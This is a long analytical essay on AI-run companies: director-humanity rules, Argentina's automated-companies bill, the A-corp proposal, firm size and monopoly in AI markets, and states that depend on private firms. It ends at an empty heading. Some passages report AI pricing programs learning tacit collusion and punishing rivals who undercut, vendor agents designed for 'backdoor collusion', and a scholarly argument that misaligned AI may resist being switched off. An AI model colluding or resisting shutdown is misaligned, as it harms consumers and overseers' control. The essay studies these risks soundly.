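LoPucki's warning seems more serious than Bayern's method because it doesn't depend on an untested reading of one statute. Banks must still identify the people behind an account, and the US tax authority requires a company applying for a tax number to name a human being as its "responsible party". But a founder can satisfy both requirements by giving her name once and then leaving the program to run the company.

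### Rules that directors be human

Delaware's corporation law requires every director to be a natural person, so neither a company nor software can serve. In Britain, at least one director of each company must be a natural person. Parliament voted in 2015 to ban companies from serving as directors, with some exceptions, but governments have not brought the ban into force. Since November 2025 new directors in Britain have also had to verify their identity, which makes it harder to register a fictitious one.

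Delaware's rule applies to corporations but not to LLCs, whose managers need not be human, which is why Bayern used an LLC. The rule also limits only who may be a director. A director can lawfully ask an AI system for advice on every decision, and the rule doesn't stop her from following it each time.

Some American legislators want to go further. An Ohio bill, HB 469, introduced in 2025, would declare AI systems non-sentient and bar them from legal personhood. It would also bar them from serving as a company's officer, director or manager, and void any such appointment. A Missouri bill has similar wording, and Utah and Idaho have already passed laws against legal personhood for AI. The Ohio bill would stop a company there from giving an AI the title of chief executive, as NetDragon did, but it would not affect a human chief executive who did whatever her software recommended.

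### Argentina's automated companies

Argentina's government sent Congress a bill on 29 May 2026 to overhaul the country's 1972 companies law. The bill would allow automated companies, which would operate through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and need no employees for ordinary operation. According to Marval's *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*, a law firm's summary, such a company would have to put the word "Automated" in its name, so suppliers and customers would at least know what they were dealing with. The bill would also bar public registries from issuing rules that restrict what it allows, so officials who discovered a problem could not easily add safeguards themselves.

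*El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial*, an iProfesional article, points out that the company, not the AI, would be the legal person and have the rights, debts and assets. But the article also cites computer scientists at the University of Buenos Aires, who found that the original text allowed AI agents to sit on boards in place of people. If AI agents held every seat, no human would have the formal authority to overrule them, so the distinction between the AI and the company would matter little in practice.

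The bill's other new form is a company version of the DAO, the blockchain-based organization in Critch's fastest scenario. The sources disagree about whether the original bill required human involvement. The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) reports that the draft already required a DAO to have a human legal representative for acts that need a person's signature. The draft would also have given a human promoter unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation and required a compliance officer wherever anti-money-laundering rules applied. iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026) reports that the original bill did not require a responsible human.

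The two accounts may describe different things, because the draft could have required several humans without making any of them answerable for the AI's decisions. A representative who signs leases does not have to supervise the program that chose them, and a promoter's liability for forming the company may not extend to what the company does three years later.

Federico Sturzenegger, the deregulation minister, defended the bill in the Senate on 24 June. *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas* (Ybarra, 2026) reports that he saw no reason to think non-human companies would be less safe. *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA* (Muñoz, 2026) reports that critics at the time raised doubts about liability, state control, money laundering and jobs. President Milei was also arguing abroad with Harari about the proposal.

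The government changed course on 19 August, when Patricia Bullrich, who leads its senators, announced that automated companies would need responsible people, so that responsibility would not disappear if one of them caused a disaster. Both iProfesional and El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) treated this as the end of the company with no human participation. However, Bullrich also said the board should include at least one *legal* person able to control automated systems, and in Argentina, as elsewhere, a company is a legal person. Both reports accordingly say the responsible party could be a natural or a legal person.

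This could leave a large gap. Suppose an automated delivery company names a second company as its responsible party, and the second company has $1,000 in the bank and a sole director in another country. A courier with a $50,000 claim would know who is responsible but be unable to collect. If the second company could itself be automated, the chain of responsible parties might never reach a human. Lawmakers could close this gap by requiring a natural person at the end of the chain. Bullrich's mention of "physical" responsible persons suggests she may want this, but the final wording was not settled when she spoke.

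### Kargieman's safeguards

The bill draws on an academic proposal by Emiliano Kargieman, the Argentine chief executive of the satellite company Satellogic. His version included supervisory bodies, insurance, a human committee with joint liability and an off switch, according to Pessarini's report for the Spanish news agency EFE, *Milei y su plan de crear un «laboratorio de impunidad artificial»*. Maximiliano Firtman, an AI specialist, told EFE that the bill doesn't specify these safeguards and called it a "delirium".

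Insurance could pay all the victims in the earlier example of a company with $2 million that causes $10 million of harm. A committee of five members with $200,000 each would add only $1 million, leaving the victims $7 million short. The committee is useful instead because its members fear losing their savings, which gives them a strong reason to check what the system is doing and to use the switch.

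The computer scientists in Buenos Aires argued that companies may cut back on supervision if the responsible people are too far removed from the consequences. They also warned that nobody can yet guarantee that an AI system will always follow its objectives or rules, especially in situations its developers did not foresee. A committee could watch the system carefully and still be surprised, so its members would probably demand insurance for themselves or refuse to serve in companies whose systems they could not understand. Such refusals would be useful because they would keep companies from using the least understood systems.

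Pablo Serdán, a lawyer who specialises in AI, raised a harder problem in comments to EFE. Criminal liability and some civil liability depend on intent or negligence, which an algorithm cannot have. He thinks it would be difficult to attribute harm to a human even if the company had registered one. A law could avoid the need to prove fault by making the registered person pay for any harm the company causes, as employers commonly do for their employees. But few people would accept that risk without a limit.

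The bill was still in committee in late September, according to Pessarini. Infobae's *Además de las leyes de Ludopatía I y II, el Senado aprobó* (2026) describes the votes in a late November Senate session and does not mention the companies bill, so the Senate had apparently not voted on it by then. No automated company exists under Argentine law, and the version that passes may differ considerably from the one Harari criticised.

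### A corporation designed for AI

Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, think some AI systems should have legal rights, first of all for human safety. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), they argue that an AI system whose goals conflict with people's has little reason to keep its promises, and some reason to resist first, if people can switch it off or take everything it has at any time. Rights to own property and enforce contracts would let it gain more by trading peacefully than by fighting, and would give it something to lose.

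*How to Count AIs* (2026), which they wrote with Yonathan Arbel, points out that a court must identify an AI system before punishing it, which is hard when a thousand copies may be running and a single task may pass through several of them. The paper proposes an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, that humans own and AI systems run. The A-corp would hold property, make contracts and face lawsuits in its own name, so a victim could sue it without working out which copy had caused the harm. Because its budget would be limited, the AI systems in charge would also have a reason to keep out others that might waste the money or get the company sued.

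An A-corp would have identifiable human owners, so it would be much clearer whom to sue than with Bayern's zero-member company. It would do less to keep a human in charge, because the owners could collect the profits, understand nothing and lose only what they had invested, like the owners of an underinsured automated company. Like Milei's argument about bankruptcy, the incentive to keep out other systems also depends on the unproven assumption that AI systems care what happens to the company.

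### Whether a figurehead is enough

Suppose a company has one human director, who owns no shares and receives $2,000 a month. An AI system prepares every decision, and she approves each one without reading it. She still satisfies Delaware's rule that a director must be a natural person. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, she has only formal authority, because the AI effectively makes the decisions and so has the real authority.

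She may still be breaking the law, because directors have duties as well as qualifications. In 1985 Delaware's highest court held directors personally liable for approving the sale of their company in a two-hour meeting without studying its value. In 2019 the same court allowed shareholders to sue the directors of an ice-cream maker, Blue Bell, after contaminated products killed three people, because the board had no system for hearing about food safety. British directors must exercise independent judgment. In 1999 an English court disqualified a resident of the island of Sark who was a director of more than a thousand companies and left others to run them. iProfesional's *¿Puede una empresa dejar sus decisiones en manos de la inteligencia artificial?* likewise argues that directors in Argentina who delegate to AI are more accountable.

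Directors owe these duties mainly to the company, so shareholders are usually the ones who enforce them. Shareholders who are happy with the AI's profits have no reason to sue a figurehead director. If a single owner appoints herself director and approves everything blindly, there may be nobody to complain until the company runs out of money and its creditors investigate. Company law therefore protects owners from a careless director far better than it protects workers, customers or the public from an AI system that the owners like.

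British law has a rule for hidden control, but it doesn't fit AI well. A "shadow director" is a person whose instructions the directors usually follow, and courts can hold that person to many of a director's duties. An AI system can't be a shadow director because it isn't a person. Its developer or the company's owner might be one, if they were deciding what the AI would recommend. If nobody was, courts could hold only the formally appointed director to those duties, even if that director just followed the AI.

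A driver who loses his account has reason to complain, and European courts already ask whether the human reviewer did anything. Lawmakers could apply the same test to boards by requiring a director of an AI-run firm to be able to obtain the information behind a decision, understand it well enough to object, and stop the system if necessary. Regulators would need the power to check this without waiting for a shareholder to sue. Bullrich's wording comes closer to such a test than Delaware's or Britain's, because it requires the ability to control the automated systems. But if a company with no money can fill the role, there might be no human in Argentina to whom the test applies.

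## Whether AI-run firms would dominate their markets

A figurehead director may let an AI system treat workers and customers badly, but those workers and customers can go elsewhere if the firm has many rivals. They could lose that choice if AI makes firms much larger.

### Where a firm stops growing

Under Coase's rule, a firm grows until organising one more transaction inside the firm costs as much as carrying it out on the market. Suppose a market transaction always costs 10, including the time spent finding a supplier and agreeing terms. Organising the *n*th transaction inside the firm costs 2 + 0.1*n*, with the cost rising because larger firms are harder to manage. The first transaction costs 2.1 and the 80th costs 10, so the firm stops growing at 80 transactions.

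More generally, if the outside cost is *m* and the inside cost starts at *a* and rises by *s* with each transaction, the firm stops at

$$n^* = \frac{m-a}{s}$$

AI could reduce *s* by helping managers keep track of more work, and *m* by making suppliers easier to find, compare and check.

| What AI makes cheaper | Cost of buying outside | Cost of organising the *n*th transaction inside | Size at which the firm stops |
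|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 2 + 0.1*n* | 80 |
| Organising inside | 10 | 2 + 0.01*n* | 800 |
| Buying outside | 4 | 2 + 0.1*n* | 20 |
| Both | 4 | 2 + 0.01*n* | 200 |

If customers want 1,000 transactions in total, the market has room for about twelve firms that handle 80 each, or fifty that handle 20 each. A firm that handled 800 would have 80 percent of the market.

In this example, the firm grows when both costs fall. It would stay at 80 only if the outside cost fell to 2.8. Coase noticed the same ambiguity in the telephone, which made it easier both to direct distant staff and to call a supplier. He concluded that the effect on firm size would depend on which cost fell more.

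Real costs do not rise in a straight line, and they differ between tasks, so the same company could use AI both to bring its accounting in-house and to buy its repairs from outside.

### The case for much larger firms

According to Hadfield and Koh, firms stop growing mostly because of human limits. People can pass on only part of what they know, and most would rather not work, so employers have to watch them. AI agents can exchange information almost instantly, and developers could in principle design them not to shirk.

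In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel uses Google as an example. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, cannot personally oversee 200,000 employees, so Patel imagines AI copies of him replacing the company's 30,000 middle managers. A central copy would learn from what all the others see. Patel thinks this would make internal organisation so much cheaper that firms "probably will become much larger", but he says he is only 25% sure that his essay roughly describes how such firms would work.

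Copying also favours large firms because a firm pays to develop its software only once. If a delivery company spends $20 million on a system that can run a depot, the system costs $2 million per depot for a company with ten depots and $20,000 for one with a thousand. Hadfield and Koh add that data from each agent's work may improve every other copy in the firm, so the largest firm's agents would also improve fastest.

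AI could also lead firms to expand into more industries. Hadfield and Koh describe a model in which firms can merge to combine their capabilities or split up. Today it is costly to keep very different capabilities in one firm. As AI lowers that cost, and as different markets come to need similar capabilities, the model's economy shifts abruptly from many specialised firms to a few large ones operating in many industries. Regulators watching the gradual fall in costs might therefore get little warning. Hadfield and Koh caution that a large firm need not have market power, since a company active in twenty industries could face strong rivals in all of them.

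There is little evidence that AI agents coordinate efficiently. Skyfall's agents passed the same job back and forth until another agent settled the matter, and Vendo lost track of orders when dozens arrived at once. Patel also argues that firms learn from profits and losses whether their plans are any good, and that even with better agents, a firm that did nearly everything internally would have fewer outside prices to correct it. He therefore doubts that a single firm will inevitably absorb the whole economy.

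Patel adds in a footnote that shareholders would know no more than they do now, while the AI systems in charge would know everything about the firm. If so, the third and fourth links in the chain could strengthen together, because the change that let the firm grow would also make it harder for its owners to follow.

### The case for smaller firms

*The Coasean Singularity* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) covers the other side of Coase's comparison, the cost of using markets. An AI agent might do much of the work that creates this cost, including checking that suppliers keep their contracts, for very little money.

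A delivery company with twelve vans might employ someone to arrange repairs because each one takes hours of phone calls. If an AI agent can collect thirty quotes, book the garage and check the invoice for a few dollars, the company no longer needs that employee. A large rival would also lose part of its advantage, because the small company could shop around as thoroughly as the rival's purchasing department.

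Shahidi and colleagues expect the boundary between making and buying to shift significantly but do not predict that firms will shrink overall. They also warn that cheap agents may create new costs. If every jobseeker can send a thousand tailored applications, employers have to pay more to sort through them. Sellers may also learn to make their prices harder for agents to compare. Price differences between shops largely survived the internet, although many economists expected easy searching to eliminate them. Something similar could keep the outside cost nearer 10 than 4.

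Patel's software gives a large firm an advantage only if its smaller rivals can't get anything similar. If a vendor rents the same depot system to everyone, a company with one depot might pay the same per depot as a company with a thousand. The prospects for small AI-run firms therefore depend partly on competition among AI suppliers.

### Whether the suppliers of AI would be monopolies

Economists call an industry a natural monopoly when one firm can serve the whole market more cheaply than two. If *C* is the cost of producing a quantity, this means that

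$$C(Q_1+Q_2) < C(Q_1)+C(Q_2)$$

AI models look like good candidates for natural monopoly, because training one is expensive and each answer is cheap to produce. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, concluded that the market for the most capable models would tend towards natural monopoly. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, found monopolies or oligopolies in parts of the AI supply chain.

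Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reply that the cost of training matters only relative to the size of the market. They use rough figures of $1 billion to train a model like GPT-5 and $5 billion to answer its users' questions, against OpenAI's expected revenue of more than $13 billion in 2025. Two firms that each trained such a model and shared these users would spend $7 billion in total, compared with $6 billion for one firm. The industry would therefore still meet the strict definition of a natural monopoly, but customers would be paying enough to support both firms.

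Goldstein and Salib's stronger argument is that imitation is cheap. They cite an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given level of capability halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $12.5 million in two years. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model for just over $5 million. V3 was much better than GPT-4, which had cost more than $100 million. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that DeepSeek's figure leaves out the earlier research, but they point out that others can now repeat the training run without repeating that research.

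They also doubt that AI will develop like social media, where each new user makes a network more valuable to the others. Developers now improve models mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to the right ones. This depends more on well-designed problems than on user data. Barnett (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. He sees little basis for antitrust action yet because large AI platforms compete with one another and with specialised developers.

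The argument about imitation is strongest for customers who are content with a six-month-old model. A delivery company might not be content with one if its rival plans routes with the newest model. The gap between leading developers and imitators could also grow if the leaders' models sped up their research so much that imitators couldn't catch up. But where developers of cheap copies let anyone download them, a firm can run the model on its own computers, and no vendor can later withdraw it.

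Goldstein and Salib describe a scenario for 2045 in which the world economy has grown to $672 trillion a year and four AI companies do about 6% of its work. Each company takes in $10 trillion, but competition holds profits to 1%, or $100 billion each. Goldstein and Salib admit that a monopoly elsewhere in the supply chain, perhaps in chips, might capture the gains. They call the four companies "immensely powerful" despite their lack of market power. A company on which thousands of firms run their operations could cause enormous disruption by changing its terms, even if its profit margin were as thin as a supermarket's.

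### What the figures show so far

Large American firms were increasing their share of corporate assets long before language models existed. Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann studied a century of American tax records and found that the largest 1% of corporations held about 70% of corporate assets in the early 1930s and about 97% in the 2010s.

Early business use of AI seems to have reinforced the advantage of large companies. Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024) used job records to measure how many AI specialists American companies employed between 2010 and 2018. Companies that invested more in AI grew faster, and the gains went mainly to those that were already large. But companies that wanted AI in those years had to hire people to build it, and now a small company can rent a model. Size still seems to help. Eurostat reported that 55% of large firms in the EU used AI in 2025, compared with 17% of small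 ones.

Small firms also show signs of growth. Americans filed about 3.5 million applications to start a business in 2019 and more than 5 million in every year from 2021 to 2024. The jump began in 2020, before ChatGPT existed, and most applications never lead to a business with employees. Carta, which keeps share records for start-ups, found that the proportion of start-ups with a single founder rose from about 24% in 2019 to 36% in the first half of 2025. This fits the idea that AI lets one person do work that used to need a team, but solo founding was already becoming more common.

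Headcount will become a worse guide to a firm's power as firms automate. Instagram had 13 employees when Facebook bought it for $1 billion in 2012, which made a very large company larger. An AI-run firm could similarly have five employees and control most of its market. Its dominance would show up in its share of sales but not in surveys that measure firm size by headcount. There are hardly any AI-run firms, so none of these figures measures them directly.

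### How a dominant firm sets a market's rules

Amazon shows what such a firm can do, although people still run it. It sets the rules for the independent merchants who sell about 60% of the items in its shops.

The most important rule is about how Amazon ranks merchants who offer the same product. Its software chooses one as the "featured offer", and that merchant gets the sale when a shopper presses the main purchase button. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) says nearly 98% of Amazon's sales go through this button, which leaves few sales for the other merchants on the page.

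Amazon also sets the fees. It takes about 15% of the price in most categories, and many merchants pay extra for advertising and for Amazon to store and deliver their goods. On a $40 lamp, these might come to $6 in commission, $6 in advertising and $9 for delivery, which leaves the merchant $19 for making the lamp and any profit. The research firm Marketplace Pulse estimated in 2023 that the typical total had passed half of the sale price. Part of this pays for delivery that the merchant would otherwise buy from someone else. The advertising fee is harder to avoid, because it pays for a place in search results that Amazon controls.

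The FTC and a group of states sued Amazon in September 2023, alleging that it takes the featured offer away from merchants who sell more cheaply on other websites. If so, Amazon influences prices in shops it does not own. Amazon says it is simply declining to promote bad deals. The judge set the trial for February 2027. In February 2026, Germany's competition authority prohibited Amazon from controlling its merchants' prices except in exceptional cases and ordered it to give up about €59 million in gains.

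Amazon also judges disputes about its own rules. Merchants it suspends appeal to Amazon, and in the United States their contracts send any further dispute to private arbitration instead of court. Those who make nearly all their sales through Amazon may go bankrupt before an arbitrator hears their case. An EU regulation that took effect in 2020 required platforms to give businesses reasons and, in most cases, 30 days' notice before closing their accounts.

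The app stores are stricter still. Apple has long required most iPhone owners to get their apps through its store, and Apple and Google have charged a standard commission of 30% on digital purchases, or 15% for small developers. In August 2020 Epic Games let Fortnite players pay it directly in the game, and both companies removed Fortnite from their stores the same day. American iPhone owners could not download it from Apple's store again until May 2025.

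Epic sued Google and Apple. A jury found in December 2023 that Google had run an illegal monopoly, and a judge ordered it to open its store to competitors. In November 2025 Epic and Google proposed a settlement that would cap Google's fees at 9% or 20%, depending on the transaction. Apple won most of its case in 2021, but the judge ordered it to let developers tell customers about other ways to pay.

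Apple allowed this but charged a 27% commission on those purchases. On a $10 purchase the developer would save 30 cents, about what a card company would charge to process the payment. In April 2025 the judge found that Apple had wilfully disobeyed her and barred it from taking any commission on such sales. An appeal court upheld her finding that December, but ruled that Apple could seek some fee. The European Commission also fined Apple €500 million in April 2025 over similar restrictions, and Apple appealed.

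These cases suggest that courts can change a dominant firm's rules but may take five years or more. An AI-run platform could revise its rules every day, so a court order against one version of a ranking formula might be obsolete before the appeal.

AI might also weaken the platforms. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish an agent that a shopper brings with her from a "bowling-shoe" agent that the platform supplies. Her own agent could compare every merchant on every site and ignore the featured offer. The platform's agent would probably work more smoothly but might steer her towards whatever earned the platform most. (One of the five economists works for Amazon, and they state that the views are their own.)

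A platform can also block outside agents. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity to stop its shopping agent from buying things on Amazon for customers. Amazon complained that the agent did not identify itself, and Perplexity replied that people should be free to choose their own assistant. If platforms can exclude agents they dislike, an agent that ignores the rankings will be much less useful to customers.

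### Prices that rise without an agreement

The FTC also accuses Amazon of using a secret program called Project Nessie to predict where other shops would copy a price increase and then raise Amazon's prices on those products. The FTC says the program brought in more than $1 billion and led other firms to raise their prices without any agreement with Amazon. Amazon says it stopped using the program years ago and that the FTC mischaracterises it.

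Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) showed how pricing programs could learn to do this to each other. They simulated two sellers whose product cost 1 to make. Ordinary competition would have produced a price of about 1.47, and a monopolist would have charged about 1.92. Each seller used a simple learning program that chose among 15 prices and remembered only the prices both had charged in the previous round. For every situation *s* and price *p*, the program kept an estimate *Q* of long-run profit and updated it after each round:

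$$Q(s,p) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,p) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{p'} Q(s',p')\right]$$

Here π is the profit just earned, *s′* is the new situation, δ is the weight on future profit and α is the speed of learning. The program usually chose the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tried another at random, and did so less often over time.

The programs eventually earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and both gradually returned to the high price. This punishment made undercutting unprofitable. Because the programs never exchanged messages, they were harder to catch than the agents in Andon's vending simulation, which emailed each other.

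With four sellers, the share of the extra profit fell to a little over half, so more competitors helped but did not restore ordinary competition. The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn. At one price change a day, 500,000 rounds would take nearly 1,400 years, although a firm could train its software in simulation first. Hadfield and Koh report a suggestion that the programs collude partly because they try too few alternatives, and that making them explore more lowers prices. If so, the problem may be easier to fix than it seems from these results. Hadfield and Koh also cite experiments in which independent agents built on language models reached high prices.

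The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, which must report their price changes to the authorities. Pricing software became widely available there in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues could not see which stations had bought it, so they looked for stations that suddenly began to change prices more often and respond to rivals faster. In the 2020 version of their study, the software raised profit margins by 9% on average but made no difference at stations without a local competitor. In places with two stations, margins did not change when only one adopted it and rose by 28% when both did.

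If the margin was 8 cents a litre, a 28% rise in it would add about €1.10 to the price of a 50-litre fill. The increase took about a year to appear, which suggests that the programs had learned to stop competing. Stations without rivals saw no increase, which supports this reading because they had no competition to lose. However, the researchers had to infer which stations used the software, which weakens the evidence.

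A different problem is that software advising competing landlords could make them more likely to raise rents together. In August 2024 the Justice Department sued RealPage, an American company whose software recommends rents, alleging that its recommendations drew on private data from competing landlords. Suppose a landlord with 100 flats fills all of them at $2,000 a month and collects $200,000. If he and his competitors all raise the rent to $2,150, he might lose five tenants and still collect $204,250. If he alone raises it, he might lose fifteen and collect only $182,750, so he gains from the increase only if the others join in.

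RealPage agreed to a proposed settlement in November 2025, without a fine or an admission of wrongdoing. The terms barred it from using competitors' private data when recommending a rent and required any private data used to train its models to be at least a year old. It also had to remove or redesign features that discouraged landlords from lowering rents. These terms address shared data, but they would not affect the programs in Calvano and colleagues' simulation, which used only public prices.

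Under American law, price-fixing requires an agreement between competitors. In August 2025 a federal appeals court rejected a case against Las Vegas Strip hotels that had used the same pricing software, because the software did not share the hotels' confidential information among them. California has since tightened its own law on pricing programs that competitors share. It may still be legal for two programs to learn separately not to undercut each other.

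Hadfield and Koh suggest that a company selling AI agents might practise "backdoor collusion" by supplying agents that are good at keeping prices high when they interact with one another. If thirty small delivery companies rented such agents, their couriers and customers would face much the same terms everywhere, although no firm had more than a few per cent of the market. A regulator who looked only at market shares would miss this. She could learn more by running copies of the agents against each other in a simulated market, making one of them cut its price, and watching whether the others punished it.

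## Who gives way when a state depends on a firm

A government can also be a customer with no alternative supplier. Armies buy satellite links from private companies, courts rent email from them, and ministries have begun to rely on AI models that only a handful of companies can build. Pasquale and Bremmer argued that some technology companies already hold powers like a state's. Who wins a dispute between a state and its supplier depends on how long the state would need to replace the firm, whether it can compel the firm to keep working in the meantime, and who sets the rules until a replacement is ready.

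Suppose one company's software runs a country's ports, and the company threatens to withdraw it unless the government drops a tax worth $1.5 billion. The country would lose $400 million a month without the software, and a replacement would take nine months, so refusing could cost $3.6 billion. A government that cared only about money would drop the tax. If a second supplier could take over in two months, refusing would cost at most $800 million, and the government would keep the tax. If a court could make the company keep the software running until the replacement was ready, refusing would cost almost nothing.

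The company might be bluffing, since it would lose a large customer. But it may never have to make the threat, because a minister who knows these numbers may not propose the tax. Such concessions leave no record, so suppliers probably have more influence than public disputes suggest.

### Companies with armies

The Dutch East India Company's 1602 charter gave it a 21-year monopoly on Dutch trade east of the Cape of Good Hope. The charter also let the company make treaties, build forts and hire soldiers in the name of the States General, the republic's assembly. *Should AIs be people too?* (Brakel 2026) calls this the first modern example of corporate personhood.

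In *Outsourcing Empire* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Phillips and J. C. Sharman explain why rulers gave away such powers. European states wanted trade and influence in places they could not afford to reach, and a company could raise the money from private investors. The Dutch Republic, then at war with Spain, also gained a fighting force in Asia that its taxpayers didn't have to fund. By this account, company-states lasted while they could do things states could not yet do, and declined as states became more capable.

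The English company started with less power. Its charter of 1600 gave it a trading monopoly and some authority over its own people. In 1661 Charles II allowed it to make war and peace with non-Christian rulers, and in 1668 he leased it Bombay for £10 a year. Its greatest power came from the Mughal emperor Shah Alam II. In 1765, a year after its army had defeated him and his allies, he granted the company the right to collect the revenue of Bengal, a province with perhaps 20 million people. By the early 1800s the company had about 200,000 soldiers.

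The historian Philip Stern argued in *The Company-State* (2011) that the English East India Company was a kind of government long before it ruled Bengal. In the seventeenth century it ran courts, taxed residents and commanded garrisons in its settlements. It drew its authority from both English charters and Asian rulers' grants, and could use one source to resist pressure from the other. If Stern is right, older histories were wrong to suggest that the company became a ruler by accident after 1757.

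In his reply to Harari about the Dutch company, which the Office of the President of Argentina published, Milei said that "it was the State that caused and allowed the abuse". "Caused" fits fairly well, because the company's charter let it use force. "Allowed" fits less well, because a letter between Amsterdam and Batavia took six months or more each way. When Governor-General Jan Pieterszoon Coen conquered the Banda Islands in 1621, officials at home could not have stopped him in time.

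The claim that the state caused company rule is much weaker for the English East India Company, because a defeated Mughal emperor granted it the right to tax Bengal. It is fair to say that the state allowed company rule. Parliament first responded by asking for a share of the revenue, and from 1767 the company agreed to pay the government £400,000 a year.

Milei added that an autonomous company would be different because the law could dissolve it. Parliament had a similar power over the East India Company because it could decline to renew the company's monopoly, but it renewed the company's privileges for decades. The government had borrowed £3.2 million from the company by 1709, and a century later duties on its tea brought in about a tenth of state revenue. Ministers also had no officials of their own to govern Bengal. A state that depends on a firm for money and administration may therefore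 be unable to close it for many years, even when the law allows it to.

The British state took control of the East India Company in stages, starting when the company needed money. A famine in Bengal, military spending and a financial crisis left it nearly bankrupt in 1772, and Parliament lent it £1.4 million. The Regulating Act of 1773 made the directors show ministers their correspondence about governing India and set up a royal court in Calcutta. In 1784 Parliament gave a board of ministers the power to direct the company's political decisions. It ended the company's monopoly of trade with India in 1813 and made it stop trading altogether in 1833. After the uprising of 1857, the Crown took over the company's territory and army in 1858.

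War with Britain in the 1780s had ruined the Dutch company, and a new revolutionary government replaced its directors in 1796. When the charter expired at the end of 1799, the state took over the debts and the colonies. Both states got their best chance to take control when the firm ran out of money. A government might never get that chance with an AI-run firm that stayed profitable.

### Starlink over Kherson

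Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, kept Ukraine's army connected after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. In July 2025 Reuters reported that Musk had ordered staff to cut coverage in areas including Kherson in September 2022, while Ukrainian troops were trying to retake the region. Reuters cited three people familiar with the order (reprinted in Insurance Journal, 2025). They said a senior engineer told colleagues "We have to do this", and that the staff complied.

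If the Reuters report is accurate, the effects were serious. Semafor's *Musk reportedly limited Ukraine’s Starlink access during 2022 counteroffensive* (2025) says that surveillance drones went dark and that long-range artillery units, which used Starlink to help aim, were also affected. According to the Ukrainian news site Babel, Musk has denied giving such an order and SpaceX called the report inaccurate. Reuters did not name its sources, so outsiders can't tell whose account is right. Ukraine retook the city of Kherson that November, so any outage delayed its army but did not stop it.

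Musk does not deny that, in the same period, he refused Ukraine's request to make Starlink work near Crimea for a drone attack on the Russian fleet. SBS's *'Ignorance and a big ego'* (2023) reports a biographer's account that Musk had spoken to senior Russian officials and feared a "mini-Pearl Harbor". So even by his own account, a private citizen decided where an army at war could use its weapons. His reason may have been good, but Ukraine's government had no way to overrule him.

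Ukraine could not compel SpaceX, an American company, to provide service, and it had little contractual protection. According to SBS, private donations and a contract with a US foreign aid agency paid for much of the early service. In June 2023 the Pentagon said it was buying Starlink services for Ukraine. The Pentagon contract improved Ukraine's position, because SpaceX wants to keep the Pentagon as a customer, but it also made Ukraine's connection depend on American policy as well as on Musk.

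Replacing Starlink would take years. SpaceX had more than 4,000 satellites in orbit by 2023, while its nearest European rival, OneWeb, has about 650. Babel reports that after relations with Washington worsened, four European operators talked to governments and EU institutions about a backup for Ukraine.

Ukraine has since worked closely with the company. In February 2026 SpaceX and Ukraine's defence ministry began blocking unregistered terminals, many of which Russian troops had been using. SpaceX still does not allow Starlink to operate over Russian territory, and Ukraine needs its agreement to change this. Volodymyr Zelenskyy, who gave Musk Ukraine's Order of Freedom, wants him to make an exception so that Ukraine's long-range drones can stay connected, PBS reports.

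### An email account in The Hague

A firm may also pass on the effects of another government's decision. In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, over the court's arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. That May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider.

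Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court as a whole. Its president, Brad Smith, said the company had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the sanctioned official, Khan, being disconnected. The two sides left it unclear who switched off his account. American law made it risky for an American company to keep serving him, so Microsoft had little choice, whoever switched it off.

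The court is not a state, but more than 120 states belong to it, and none of them could order Microsoft to restore the account. In October 2025 the court said it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source package. Many suppliers offer email and word processing, so the court could choose a substitute within months. An organisation that had built its work around one company's AI agents would probably need much longer.

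Singh and Reuel cite Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, political scientists who study "weaponized interdependence", for the idea that states become vulnerable when they rely on platforms that transnational companies control. In Khan's case, the vulnerability benefited the company's home state. A government that rents an AI system from a foreign vendor should therefore ask who can give the vendor orders, as well as whether it trusts the vendor.

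### Ant Group's listing

China's government has shown how much a state can do to a firm at home. Ant Group runs Alipay, a payment app with about a billion users, and planned to list its shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong on 5 November 2020. The sale would have raised more than $34 billion, a world record. On 24 October Jack Ma, who controlled Ant, criticised Chinese regulation and accused the banks of thinking like pawnshops. Regulators summoned him on 2 November, and the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing the next day.

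The authorities cited changes in regulation. Draft rules published that week would have required online lenders to fund at least 30% of loans they made jointly with banks. Ant had arranged about 1.7 trillion yuan of consumer credit and kept only about 2% of it on its own books. If the rule had covered all of that credit, Ant would have had to fund about 510 billion yuan instead of about 34 billion. So the regulators had a real concern about risk, but the timing suggests that they also wanted to punish Ma. Outsiders can't tell which motive mattered more.

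Ant restructured under the central bank's supervision, and Ma gave up control in January 2023. Alipay worked normally throughout. Hundreds of millions of people needed the app, but the state never had to replace it because it could make the owners run it differently. A state's power to compel a firm can therefore matter more than the time needed to replace that firm. China's leaders could use this power quickly because no independent court could stop them, but a government with fewer legal limits can also more easily punish a firm for criticism.

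### The Pentagon and Anthropic

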